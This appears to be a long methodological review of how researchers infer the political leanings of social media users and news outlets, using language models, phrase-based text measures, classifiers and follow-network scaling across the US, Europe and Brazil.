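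A researcher can handle such posts by letting the model decline to answer. *Polarization by Default* (2026) instructs models to answer "unknown" when there is too little evidence, whereas Lee and colleagues made them pick a party every time. Their maximum-confidence method discards a user's lower-confidence texts, but a user whose highest-confidence text scores only 1 still gets a label. With an "unknown" option, fewer users would be labeled, but the remaining labels would probably be more accurate.

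### Politics in writing about other things

Some topics reveal much more about a user's politics than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o classified users with an F1 of 0.742 from arguments about religion, almost as high as the 0.750 from politics. The scores for science (0.698) and health (0.687) were also fairly high. Sports, music, fashion and films were the least informative. The ranking of topics was similar for both models and on both sites.

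Lee and colleagues found that a topic tends to be more revealing of a user's politics if its language resembles political language (a correlation of 0.57 across topics on Debate.org) and if the people who discuss it also discuss politics (0.63). These explanations are hard to separate because people who argue about politics also use political vocabulary when they discuss other topics.

The researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts containing a given word to see which words mattered. Confidence was low for texts with "penny", "foods" or "car" and high for those with "tax", "abortion" or "climate". It was also high for "Tesla" in forums about cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. Democrats mentioned Taylor Swift much more often than Republicans did, so a word count would also show that her name is politically informative. But both parties used "abortion"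 and "minimum wage" about equally, and texts with those words were still among the easier ones to classify, so the model must have used the surrounding words.

GPT-4o sorted Reddit's forums into topics from their descriptions, and some political forums were counted as non-political as a result. It put Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy, climateskeptics under science and MarchAgainstNazis under society. Lee and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier to recognise political texts and removing those it found. They tried this on half of the users, and GPT-4o's F1 from the remaining writing was 0.722 on Reddit and 0.670 on Debate.org, compared with 0.799 and 0.685 for all users without the filter. They call the result robust, and the scores did stay far above chance, but a good part of the original Reddit score seems to have come from political talk in forums classed as non-political.

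Even the lower figures worry Lee and colleagues, because someone who avoids politics online may still reveal a party preference through posts about health or cars. A campaign could use such guesses to send tailored messages to millions of people without their consent. The guesses can be useful without being right about any particular person, and making them no longer requires experts or training data. Chatbots can make similar inferences about their own users. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people who never stated their politics, and its later answers matched the views the remarks implied.

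### How programs misread posts

Suppose the Ohio user writes, "Wonderful, another tax cut for billionaires. That should fill the potholes on my street." A model that takes the post literally would conclude that she supports the tax cut. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on detecting irony in 500 tweets and reported F1 scores of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80. Larger models would presumably do better. A model that misses the irony may still infer the right party, because complaints about "billionaires" are more common on the left and the model may rely on that word alone.

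Quotation causes a similar problem. In the post "'Nobody needs more than one gun.' My senator, who has six bodyguards", the quoted words express a liberal view that the writer probably doesn't hold. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) measured a closely related error, in which a model can't tell whether someone is making a harmful statement or repeating it to object. The models' average error rates were between 12% and 16% for hate speech and between 14% and 37% for misinformation. GPT-4, the best of them, still labelled as misinformation 10% of the posts that repeated misinformation to rebut it. Researchers can automatically delete the quoted part of a quote tweet, as Eady and colleagues did with links, but not a quotation that the user has typed out.

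"The Democrats folded on health care again. What are they for?" could come from a Republican or a socialist. A program that treats criticism of a party as opposition to it will make the same mistake as the roll-call models that rank members of the Squad as moderates. Users in Wojcieszak and colleagues' study often criticised their own side, so such posts are probably common. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that a text's emotional tone skewed how large language models classified its stance, and that the bias was relatively large for targets such as Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and abortion. A model that relies on tone is likely to put a party's internal critics on the wrong side, though the study doesn't show how often this happens.

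Other posts mention a political topic without taking a position, such as "The abortion hearing has moved to room 204." Keywords are poor at distinguishing these from posts that do take a position. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) collected 168,591 posts that contained at least one of 253 political terms. A language model then classified them, and people settled the cases where its answers conflicted. In the final labels, 61% of the posts were unrelated to politics. AI agents wrote all the collected posts, so the share among human posts may well differ.

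Models can also make the opposite mistake and miss a stance. In Kotte's 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but the three models put the figure at 28%, 44% and 44%, mostly because they labelled too many tweets as neutral. Asking the models to reason step by step raised one model's figure to 54% and made another slightly worse. A researcher who relied on these labels would conclude that opinion was fairly evenly divided and would mistake many firm opponents of abortion for undecided people.

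The political associations of words can also change. Liberals once told each other to "stay woke", but "woke" is now mostly a complaint made by conservatives. "Traded the truck in for a Tesla" suggested an environmentalist in 2018, but much less so after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, campaigned for Trump in 2024. A model trained mostly on older text may interpret such posts by their older associations. Lee and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but they find that talk about entertainment revealed more about users' politics on Reddit in 2024 than on Debate.org, whose debates ended in 2018. They suggest that lifestyle topics have become more political.

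A human reader would interpret most of these posts by looking at what else the person had written, and models benefit from this too. *Read Between the Lines* (Sucu et al., 2025) reports that adding information about the user to the instructions improved the accuracy of stance labels on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%.

But context can also override the text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four language models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They showed every statement once without a party and once with each of four party names. Adding the Greens' name made the models 14 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 17 points more likely to call it negative. Human coders in an earlier experiment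 had reacted only to those two parties, but the models also reacted to the names of the two parties nearer the centre.

Using the party name can be reasonable, since "a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something stricter when the Freedom Party promises it. But this kind of cue creates a practical problem when labelling users. If a program reads the Ohio user's profile along with each of her posts, one word in the profile can shift its reading of every post in the same direction. The program then counts her thirty posts as thirty pieces of evidence, even though they mostly repeat the evidence from that word.

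The models have political leanings themselves, usually to the left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that they were closer to left-leaning parties, especially for larger models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that answers from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models fell on the libertarian left, although the same models rated themselves as centrist. These leanings don't show that the models mislabel other people's writing, since a left-wing political scientist can still recognise a conservative. To test whether they do, a researcher would have to compare the error rates for Democrats and Republicans. If a model labels 30% of Republicans as Democrats and 10% of Democrats as Republicans, an evenly divided population will look 60% Democratic.

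### Test statements and real posts

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to score the political lean of about 62 million posts from pages and groups that American users followed. They first tested the model on two sets of political statements. It was right 98% of the time on TwinViews-13k, which pairs left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic, and 84.5% of the time on statements derived from a Pew Research Center survey of Harris and Trump supporters.

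The error rate was nearly eight times as high on one set as on the other, with the same model and task. If those rates carried over to the Facebook posts, the model would misclassify about 1.2 million of them at the lower rate and 9.6 million at the higher. The true number could be higher because both sets consist of statements that express a political view, without the sarcasm, quotations or missing context of real posts. Many posts are also captions to a picture or video that the model never saw. Zaman and colleagues checked 500 real posts and found that the model distinguished political posts from the rest with about 97% accuracy, but they report no such check for distinguishing left from right.

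A model can also get the totals right while misclassifying many individual texts. One of Kotte's models correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. A method could likewise estimate the share of Democrats on a platform correctly while mislabelling many users. Kotte recommends labelling a small sample of the texts being studied by hand before using a model on the rest, and counting the model's false positives and false negatives separately.

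## Placing outlets by reading their articles or asking a language model

Researchers can also estimate an outlet's political leaning from its articles, without knowing who shares them. They can compare the outlet's language with that of politicians, or train a program to classify its articles as left, centre or right. A newer approach is to ask a language model about the outlet by name, which requires no articles.

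### Newspapers that sound like politicians

*The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) lists comparing outlets' language with politicians' language as one of three broad approaches to measuring media bias. It cites two prominent papers for this approach. In one of them, *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro asked, in effect, how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

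Politicians often choose different words for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the federal tax on what people leave when they die. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", but the more conservative *Washington Times* used it only 1.3 times as often.

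To find such phrases automatically, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted every two-word and three-word phrase in the 2005 record of congressional speeches, ignoring very common words such as "the". They dropped phrases that newspapers rarely print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and ones that appear everywhere, such as "third quarter". They then kept the 1,000 phrases with the highest chi-squared statistic, which is large when the parties' use of a phrase differs by more than chance would explain. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favoured phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

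They measured each politician's position by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the politician's district or state. For each phrase, they fitted a straight line relating this vote share to how much of the politician's speech the phrase made up. A newspaper's score is the vote share that best fits its use of all the phrases.

This invented example has four phrases, two politicians and one newspaper. Each column shows how often one politician or the newspaper used each phrase, as a share of their uses of all four.

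| Phrase | Democrat (Bush vote 40%) | Republican (Bush vote 60%) | Newspaper | Bush vote implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 10% | 40% | 20% | 47% |
| estate tax | 50% | 20% | 45% | 43% |
| border security | 10% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| minimum wage | 30% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The newspaper's 20% for "death tax" is a third of the way from the Democrat's 10% to the Republican's 40%. A third of the way from a Bush vote of 40% to one of 60% is about 47%. The other phrases imply slightly different figures, and the method combines them with this formula:

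score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Here f is the phrase's share in the newspaper, and a and b are the intercept and slope of the phrase's line. This is the same as averaging the last column with each phrase weighted by its squared slope. The two tax phrases have slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, so each gets a weight of 2.25, while the other two each get a weight of 1. The newspaper's score is 46%, slightly left of the midpoint between the two politicians. A phrase that both parties use equally has a slope of zero and doesn't affect the score.

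Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily newspapers, which together had 74% of American daily circulation. When they applied the method to members of Congress, the scores correlated at 0.61 with the Bush vote. The square of 0.61 is 0.37, so if the method works equally well on newspapers, about 63% of the variation in their scores is noise. The newspapers' scores correlated at 0.40 with ratings that users of Mondo Times, a media directory, gave to some of the larger papers.

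Some of the errors arise because a phrase can be partisan in Congress but not in a newspaper. "African American" is a strong sign of a liberal speaker in Congress. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, used the phrase so often that the newspaper's score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. Gentzkow and Shapiro left it out of their analysis.

Quotations and opinion pieces are another problem, because the method is meant for news reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked where "death tax" had appeared and found that about half of the articles were clearly or possibly opinion pieces, and that the phrase was inside quotation marks in 36% of cases. Across the seven phrases they checked, the figures were 22% and 10%, respectively. Sobhy (2026), in *FrIdéo*, tries to correct for this in France by separating plain uses of loaded words from uses where the writer signals distance from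 them. This text measure is one of nine kinds of evidence combined into a score for 30 French outlets, which range from *L'Humanité* on the far left to *Valeurs actuelles* on the far right.

Newspapers' language followed the politics of the places where they sell. Local voting explained about 20% of the variation in the scores, while the identity of the owner explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If 63% of the variation is noise, local voting explains about half of the rest. To check that the newspapers weren't changing how people voted, Gentzkow and Shapiro replaced the vote with local churchgoing, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect, and got a similar estimate.

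Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, replaced the phrase list with a language model. They trained RoBERTa to predict a politician's party from the text of news articles the politician had tweeted, then used it to score more than nine million articles from almost 300 newspapers. Its scores were closer to human coders' judgements than those from older word-count methods. When journalists changed newspapers, the slant of their articles moved 77% of the way from the old paper's average to the new one's. Boxell and colleagues estimate that journalists account for only 14% of the differences in average slant between outlets.

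The method scores text, but its training labels depend on who tweets the articles. If Republicans tweet a neutral report about falling unemployment because it makes their president look good, the model learns to treat similar reports as conservative.

### Classifiers that recognise the outlet

*We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) is about classifying single articles as left, centre or right. Earlier researchers had mostly given every article its outlet's label, but AllSides also labels some articles individually, and Baly and colleagues collected 34,737 of these articles from 73 outlets. Only 3.1% of them had a different label from their outlet.

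A program could therefore get almost 97% of the labels right by recognising the outlet, without learning anything about politics. Baly and colleagues removed the names of outlets and authors from the text, but an outlet's style is harder to remove. When they trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to predict which of the 73 outlets an article came from instead of its political label, it was right 80.1% of the time.

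To find out how much this mattered, they tested programs on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets, both with and without other articles from those outlets in the training data.

| Program | Other articles from the same outlets in training | Outlets new to the program |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 66.2% | 32.3% |

The test articles were the same both times, so the drop shows how much the programs depended on having seen the outlets before. On new outlets, both programs did worse than giving every article the most common label, which would have been right 41.7% of the time. Researchers usually split all the articles at random into training and test sets, which would have produced only the results in the first column.

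Baly and colleagues tried to train BERT not to rely on an article's outlet. In adversarial training, a second network learns to identify the outlet from BERT's internal representation of an article, and BERT is penalised whenever the second network succeeds. This raised accuracy on new outlets to 46.2%. A triplet loss, the same kind of penalty that Retweet-BERT uses for pairs of users, raised it to 51.4%. It moves articles with the same label from different outlets closer together, and articles with different labels from the same outlet further apart. Pairs of the second kind are scarce, because nearly all of an outlet's articles have the same label.

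The largest improvement came from adding information about the outlet's audience. For each outlet, Baly and colleagues summarised the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 of its Twitter followers. With these summaries and the triplet loss, accuracy on new outlets reached 72.0%. The followers' profiles alone gave 62.7%, more than any method that used only the articles.

The profiles are the same for every article from an outlet, so on their own they can't distinguish between its articles. The test included only 12 outlets, and getting one more wrong would lower the score by about eight percentage points, so the 62.7% is a rough figure. Still, an article's label was easier to infer from the outlet's followers than from the article itself.

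These results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models still make many errors. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 12,000 articles from the same collection, with equal numbers of each label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 48.0% of them correctly and GPT-5 47.5%, while Ministral 3, a small open model, got 33.5%, no better than guessing. The commercial models labelled too many articles as centre. Stronger models released since then may do better.

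In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026), training GPT-4o-mini on AllSides labels raised its F1 on AllSides articles from 0.50 to 0.72. Some of that gain may come from learning to recognise outlets, which Chatterjee's analysis doesn't account for. Models without this training also relied more on tone than AllSides' raters did. For example, more positive coverage of Donald Trump moved Llama 3.3's labels to the right about 2.5 times as far as it moved the human labels.

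The labels may partly explain the low scores. Green and colleagues found that readers could tell which stories in an outlet would appeal to the other side, yet AllSides' article labels almost always match the outlet's label. Many plain reports are probably labeled left or right mainly because of where they appeared, and a model given only the text doesn't have that information.

Models agree much better with people when both score the partisanship of a particular piece of news. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models with human coders on 250 television segments. Scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human scores, and those from two open models for about 75%. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a GPT model without special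 training agreed more closely with human annotators of news articles than BERT and RoBERTa did.

### Putting fact-checkers' questions to a language model

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that rates thousands of outlets for political bias and reliability. To rate bias, its staff consider an outlet's positions on 16 policy areas, including abortion, taxes, immigration and gun rights. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about outlets' positions on the same areas.

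Mujahid and colleagues gave the model an outlet's web address, one policy area, and MBFC's definitions of the left-wing and right-wing positions on it. The model had to answer "left", "right" or "unknown" from its training data alone and give a reason. They also wrote 18 questions of their own, such as whether the site was pro-Trump or where it stood on climate change. They combined the answers about each outlet into one text and trained a second model, BERT, to predict MBFC's rating from it. They trained BERT on 80% of the outlets and tested it on the rest.

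The political bias data covered 2,142 outlets that MBFC rates as left, centre or right. The table compares the method with simpler ones that ask a model for the rating directly.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "centre" | 42.7% |
| GPT-3.5, given the outlet's name | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5, given the name and five recent articles | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the outlet's name | 87.4% |
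| Llama 3 70B, given the name and five recent articles | 75.0% |
| BERT, trained on GPT-3.5's answers to the policy questions | 93.5% |

BERT predicted an outlet's leaning more accurately from GPT-3.5's reasons alone (90.5%) than from its one-word answers alone (86.9%). On a five-point scale that included centre-left and centre-right, the best accuracy was 70%. That test used only the researchers' own questions, because MBFC doesn't define the intermediate positions. The method is therefore good at identifying which way an outlet leans but much less reliable at judging how far.

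Mujahid and colleagues compare their result with earlier systems that classify outlets from their articles, Wikipedia pages and social media, an approach Baly and others used in 2018. The best accuracy they cite for such systems was 85.3% in 2020 and 92.1% in 2022. The data sets differ, so an improvement of one or two points is weak evidence that one system is better.

Using an old ranking of websites by traffic, Mujahid and colleagues found that errors were concentrated among the less popular outlets. Accuracy was also higher for American outlets than for foreign ones. The method therefore works best on outlets that people have already written a lot about, many of which have published ratings. Researchers need it most for new or obscure sites, where it is least reliable.

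Another way to place lesser-known outlets is to measure their coverage in bulk. *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets* uses themes and other features from GDELT, a large database of world news, and doesn't depend on how outlets write about American politicians.

### Judgement or memory

MBFC's ratings are public, and a language model's training data probably includes many of them. When the model gives the same rating as MBFC, it may have inferred the outlet's politics from what it learned about its coverage, or it may be reproducing MBFC's rating. Testing on new outlets doesn't solve this problem for Mujahid and colleagues, because the outlets were new to BERT but very likely not to GPT-3.5, which supplied the answers.

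Language models can rate outlets without reading their articles. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 sites and asked for a rating from far left to far right. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's, but GPT-4 did not rate about two thirds of the sites, so this figure presumably covers only the other 2,000 or so. Sites that MBFC placed in the centre were more likely to go unrated, which probably raised the correlation, because outlets near the extremes are easier to put in order. The correlation was 0.64 for the least popular quarter of sites.

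Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models read the homepages of 2,286 news sites and rate their reliability and political orientation. The models' political labels agreed strongly with those of the rating company NewsGuard. To test whether seeing a site's content makes a difference, the researchers also had models rate reliability from the web address alone. Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77, so most of the agreement did not depend on the homepage. This comparison covered only reliability, but the results for Llama 3 70B in the table above suggest that the same is true of politics, since adding articles made its answers worse.

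However, the models don't seem to be repeating MBFC's labels word for word. If GPT-4 were, it should distinguish MBFC's "left" sites from its "far-left" ones, but among sites on the left its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with MBFC's, compared with 0.43 on the right. (Both figures would be lower than the overall correlation in any case, because each group covers only a small part of the scale.) GPT-3.5 also did poorly when asked for a rating directly, although BERT could predict the rating from GPT-3.5's answers about policy.

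GPT-4 rated *The Economist* centre-right, for example, while MBFC rates it as centre, and AllSides and another rating company, Ad Fontes Media, put it slightly to the left. GPT-4's explanation cited the magazine's support for free markets but also mentioned its socially liberal positions. That answer isn't a copy of any of the three ratings, but GPT-4 could have produced it without analysing the magazine's articles, because many people have described *The Economist* in those terms.

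The most likely explanation is that the models' ratings reflect an outlet's general reputation, which is shaped by published ratings, encyclopedia entries, news stories and online arguments. A model's rating can be accurate, but its agreement with MBFC isn't independent evidence that MBFC is right. If MBFC has misjudged a well-known outlet and others have repeated the mistake, the model's rating will probably contain the same mistake.

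Researchers could test whether a model is judging the articles or remembering the outlet by giving it articles from outlets founded after its training ended, and comparing its ratings with those of people who read the same articles. They could also put one outlet's name on another's articles. If the rating changed to match the name, the model would be relying on reputation. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found a similar effect when they added party names to political statements.

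### When the text and the audience disagree

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's study, local voting explained only about half of the variation in newspapers' language, even after allowing for noise. Many papers must therefore lean differently from the places where they sell.

An outlet's placement can also depend on which feature of its content is measured. *NewsHomepages* (2025) used models trained on the layout of outlets' homepages to predict which stories each outlet would treat as most newsworthy. Of the nine outlets compared, Breitbart and the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* were among the pairs that agreed most. They may give prominence to the same stories because both want political conflict on the front page, while describing it in opposite ways to opposite audiences. A measure based on story choice would place them close together, although one based on who shares their articles would place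 them far apart.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s news and opinion pages differ so much that its text score depends on which of them a researcher includes, while its audience score mixes the sharers of both. None of these scores is the outlet's true position, because each measure answers a different question:

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Phrase method | Does the outlet use the language of Republicans or of Democrats in Congress? |
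| Classifier trained on politicians' tweets | Which party's politicians would share articles like these? |
| Classifier trained on AllSides labels | How would AllSides label these articles? |
| Language model given only the outlet's name | What is the outlet's reputation in the model's training data? |
| Audience score | Which side shares or views the outlet? |

Suppose a website with no declared party allegiance publishes plain reports on crime and the border, and conservatives share most of them. The phrase method might put the site near the middle, while its audience score is +0.5. The phrase method is better for studying whether the site's readers see partisan language, and the audience score is better for studying whether liberals and conservatives get their news from different places. A language model may not help if few people have written about the site.

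## When one left-right axis is not enough

Correspondence analysis and Barberá's follow model both find the axis along which users' choices of accounts differ most. Researchers then have to name that axis, and most call it ideology if socialists are at one end and conservatives at the other. That label usually fits in the United States, but in a country with more parties or strong regional loyalties, the main axis may reflect something other than ideology.

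Imagine a country with a north and a south, each with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users and politicians. Users choose politicians from their own region 90% of the time and from their own side 80% of the time, and neither choice affects the other. Two northerners would divide their follows like this:

| Politicians | Left-wing northerner | Right-wing northerner |
|---|---|---|
| Northern left | 72% | 18% |
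| Northern right | 18% | 72% |
| Southern left | 8% | 2% |
| Southern right | 2% | 8% |

Correspondence analysis finds a regional axis with a strength of 0.8 (2 × 0.9 − 1) and a left-right axis with a strength of 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1). The main axis therefore separates north from south, and these two users get the same score despite their opposite politics. If people chose their own region only 70% of the time, the regional axis's strength would fall to 0.4, and the left-right axis would be the main one.

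Language could have the same effect as region, because people tend to follow politicians whose posts they can read. Politicians' popularity could too, if some users follow only the leaders of several parties while others follow little-known backbenchers. Attitudes to the establishment could also have this effect, if some users follow outsiders on both the left and the right.

Region and ideology are unrelated in this example, so each gets its own axis. If most left-wing users lived in the north, the main axis would mix the two, and a low score could mean a user was left-wing, northern or both.

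### Five European countries

The party positions that Barberá estimated in Europe mostly matched the expert survey, but there were several exceptions:

| Country | Where the scores looked right | Where they looked doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Labour is left of the Conservatives | The Liberal Democrats almost overlap with the Conservatives |
| Germany | The three parties of the right are together | Die Linke, the most left-wing party, is too close to the centre |
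| Netherlands | Most parties | The Socialist Party and the right-wing Party for Freedom are slightly too close to the centre |
| Spain | The Socialists are left of the People's Party, with a centre party between them | The Communists overlap with the Socialists |
| Italy | The main left and right parties are on the correct sides | No clear error |

Barberá suggests that the Liberal Democrats' governing coalition with the Conservatives at the time may explain their position on the British axis. If so, the axis partly separated the government from the opposition.

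He suggests that the scale may combine several dimensions for the parties at the extremes. Political scientists usually describe European politics with two dimensions, whereas in the United States, economic and social positions are highly correlated. He doesn't test this possibility.

An axis that mixes economic position with distrust of the establishment would explain Die Linke's position well. If the axis is the average of the two, a radical left party with −2 on economics and +1 on distrust gets −0.5, while a social democratic party with −1 on both gets −1. The radical party then appears more moderate.

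The Dutch result needs a slightly different explanation, because adding distrust to the scale would move the Socialist Party and the Party for Freedom in the same direction, not both towards the centre. If some anti-establishment users follow both parties, the parties will end up closer together on a single axis than their policies justify.

Barberá estimated ideology separately for each country, so a score of +1 in Spain doesn't mean the same as +1 in Germany. He suggests linking the scales through users who follow politicians in several countries, or through the groups that national parties join in the European Parliament.

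### France, Brazil and Britain

The radical left was also hard to place in France. Briatte and Gallic (2015), in *Recovering the French Party Space from Twitter Data*, applied Barberá's model to French politicians and reported interim results for 418 of them. The order of the parties closely matched expert ratings, except for the Communists and two mixed groups of small parties. Briatte and Gallic suggest that too few Communists were on Twitter, which is plausible, since only 23 of the 1,008 politicians in their full sample were Communists. But Die Linke was similarly hard to place, so the use of a single axis may also be a cause.

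Later French studies used more axes. *Your most telling friends* (2021) interpreted the first axis of the follow network as economic left and right, and the second as attitudes towards European integration. *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (2023) placed 813 members of parliament and 230,254 followers on four scales: left-right, nationalism, attitudes towards the European Union, and hostility to elites.

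Brazil is a harder test, with 28 parties in its lower house after the 2014 election. In *Politics on the Web*, Martins de Souza, Guedes da Graça and dos Santos Silva (2017) scored 354 federal deputies by which of 391 popular accounts each followed. For the 200 deputies who also had roll-call scores, the two measures correlated at 0.80. That is lower than Barberá's 0.94 for the US House but higher than the 0.57 they cite from a similar study of Polish legislators.

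The parties' average scores matched other measures much less well. They correlated at only 0.25 with left-right positions from an anonymous survey of legislators, at 0.45 (ignoring the sign) with a measure of government against opposition, and at −0.30 with the same roll-call scores that had closely matched individual deputies' scores. The paper doesn't explain this contrast, though it may arise partly because tiny parties count as much as large ones in the averages.

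The Brazilian axis seems to mix left-right ideology with the divide between government and opposition. The governing Workers' Party and its main rival for the presidency, the PSDB, were at opposite ends, much further apart than on most left-right measures, as if the axis separated government from opposition. But PSOL, which opposed the government from the left, was close to the Workers' Party, and several of the government's centre-right partners were far from it, as they would be on a left-right axis. Martins de Souza and colleagues think that the axis is mainly ideological, but that the presidential rivalry pushed the Workers' Party and the PSDB apart, because people who followed one seldom followed the other.

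The agreement with roll calls can't settle this. Brazilian governments bargain for votes, so a deputy's voting record also reflects both ideology and support for the government.

In Britain, the problem was region, so Gaughan left the nationalist parties out when he built the axis. Scottish MPs from other parties, for example, also appeared too close to the Scottish National Party. He added the 66 nationalist MPs afterwards. The experts' ratings agreed closely with his scores, but they covered only 30 MPs, none from a nationalist party, so they don't show whether the nationalist MPs were placed correctly.

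The corrected scores also helped to predict whom Conservative MPs endorsed in the party's 2022 leadership contest. Each unit further to the right multiplied the odds of endorsing Liz Truss over Rishi Sunak by about 12, but the median supporters of the two candidates were only 0.16 units apart, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

### Naming two axes with expert ratings

A second axis is easy to calculate but harder to name. Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme (2025) calculated and named one for Germany in *A political cartography of news sharing*. They applied correspondence analysis to 433 members of the federal parliament and 1.2 million Twitter users who each followed at least three of them.

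The second strongest axis mostly reflected popularity. Its rank correlation with the politicians' follower counts was 0.79, compared with less than 0.16 for the first and third axes. Party leaders were close together on it whatever their party, while members of the same party were widely spread. Correspondence analysis adjusts for how many followers each account has, but that evidently wasn't enough. Some users may follow only famous politicians, which would create a pattern that the adjustment doesn't remove.

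The researchers therefore dropped the second axis and made a map from the first and third. To find out what the directions on the map meant, they used the 2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which 421 political scientists rated parties on many issues. They placed each party at the average position of its politicians, and then rotated the map one degree at a time. Rotating a map by an angle θ changes a position (x, y) to:

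x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = y cos θ − x sin θ

A party at (1, 0.5), for example, moves to (1.12, −0.07) when θ is 30°. The distances between parties and users stay the same, so rotation changes only how researchers describe the map. At each angle, Gaisbauer and colleagues correlated the parties' horizontal positions with the experts' left-right ratings, and their vertical positions with the ratings on each of 32 other issues. They looked for the angle that maximized the sum of the two correlations.

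Four issues matched the vertical axis almost equally well: giving power to the people instead of elected representatives, European integration, the EU's internal market and trade protectionism. The best angles for the four were within 22 degrees of one another, so the researchers averaged the angles. The horizontal axis then correlated at 0.94 with the left-right ratings, and the vertical axis at more than 0.9 with each of the four issues.

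These correlations are less impressive than they look because they cover only seven parties, and one of them, the right-wing populist AfD, is far from the rest. If two measures were uncorrelated across six parties, each with a standard deviation of 1, but both placed a seventh party six units above the others' average, they would still correlate at 0.84 across all seven. The vertical axis clearly separates the AfD from the other parties, but the correlations don't show how well it orders those six.

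Die Linke is the furthest left on this map and, apart from the AfD, the most sceptical of elites and the EU. This fits Barberá's suggestion that his single axis had combined two dimensions, but it isn't independent proof, because the researchers chose the angle partly to match the experts' left-right ratings.

They then mapped who had shared links to 26 German news outlets in March 2023. On the left-right axis, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was left of centre, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* near the middle and *Die Welt* to the right, and the differences between them looked gradual. On the full map, the first two had fairly similar sharers, and only *Die Welt* had many sharers in the area around the AfD. This was partly visible on the left-right axis, where *Die Welt* also had more far-right sharers, but that axis couldn't show how far those people were from ordinary conservatives.

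The map also helps to distinguish outlets that seem alike. The magazine *Focus* and the alternative news site *NachDenkSeiten* both had sharers near the AfD and far from it. Most *Focus* stories appealed to one group or the other. For example, people far from the AfD shared a report about low water in the Rhine, while an article criticising a minister's heating law spread mostly among people near the party. *NachDenkSeiten* stories more often attracted both left-wing and right-wing sharers, so the stories' average positions fell between Die Linke and the AfD. On a left-right axis, such a story would look centrist, although few centrists had shared it.

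The political leanings of the people who share an outlet's stories can also vary by topic. *Focus* and *Die Welt* had nearly the same average position, but people left of centre shared many of *Focus*'s climate stories, while *Die Welt*'s climate stories spread mainly among users near the AfD.

Gaisbauer and colleagues chose these examples to show what the method can do, so the examples don't establish how common such differences are. The method also has the usual coverage problem, since about 40% of the shares came from people who followed fewer than three of the politicians and so have no position on the map.

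### Ratings of Community Notes

On X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X wants to publish notes that people with different views find helpful, so its system estimates the raters' viewpoints from their ratings. With 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, it predicts:

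rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a baseline, iᵤ is how generous the rater is and iₙ is how helpful people of all viewpoints find the note. The positions of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

If the first three terms add up to 0.5 and a note is at +0.5, the predicted rating is 0.9 from a rater at +0.8 and 0.1 from a rater at −0.8. A note at zero whose first three terms add up to 0.9 would get 0.9 from both raters. X publishes notes like the second one, which have a high iₙ.

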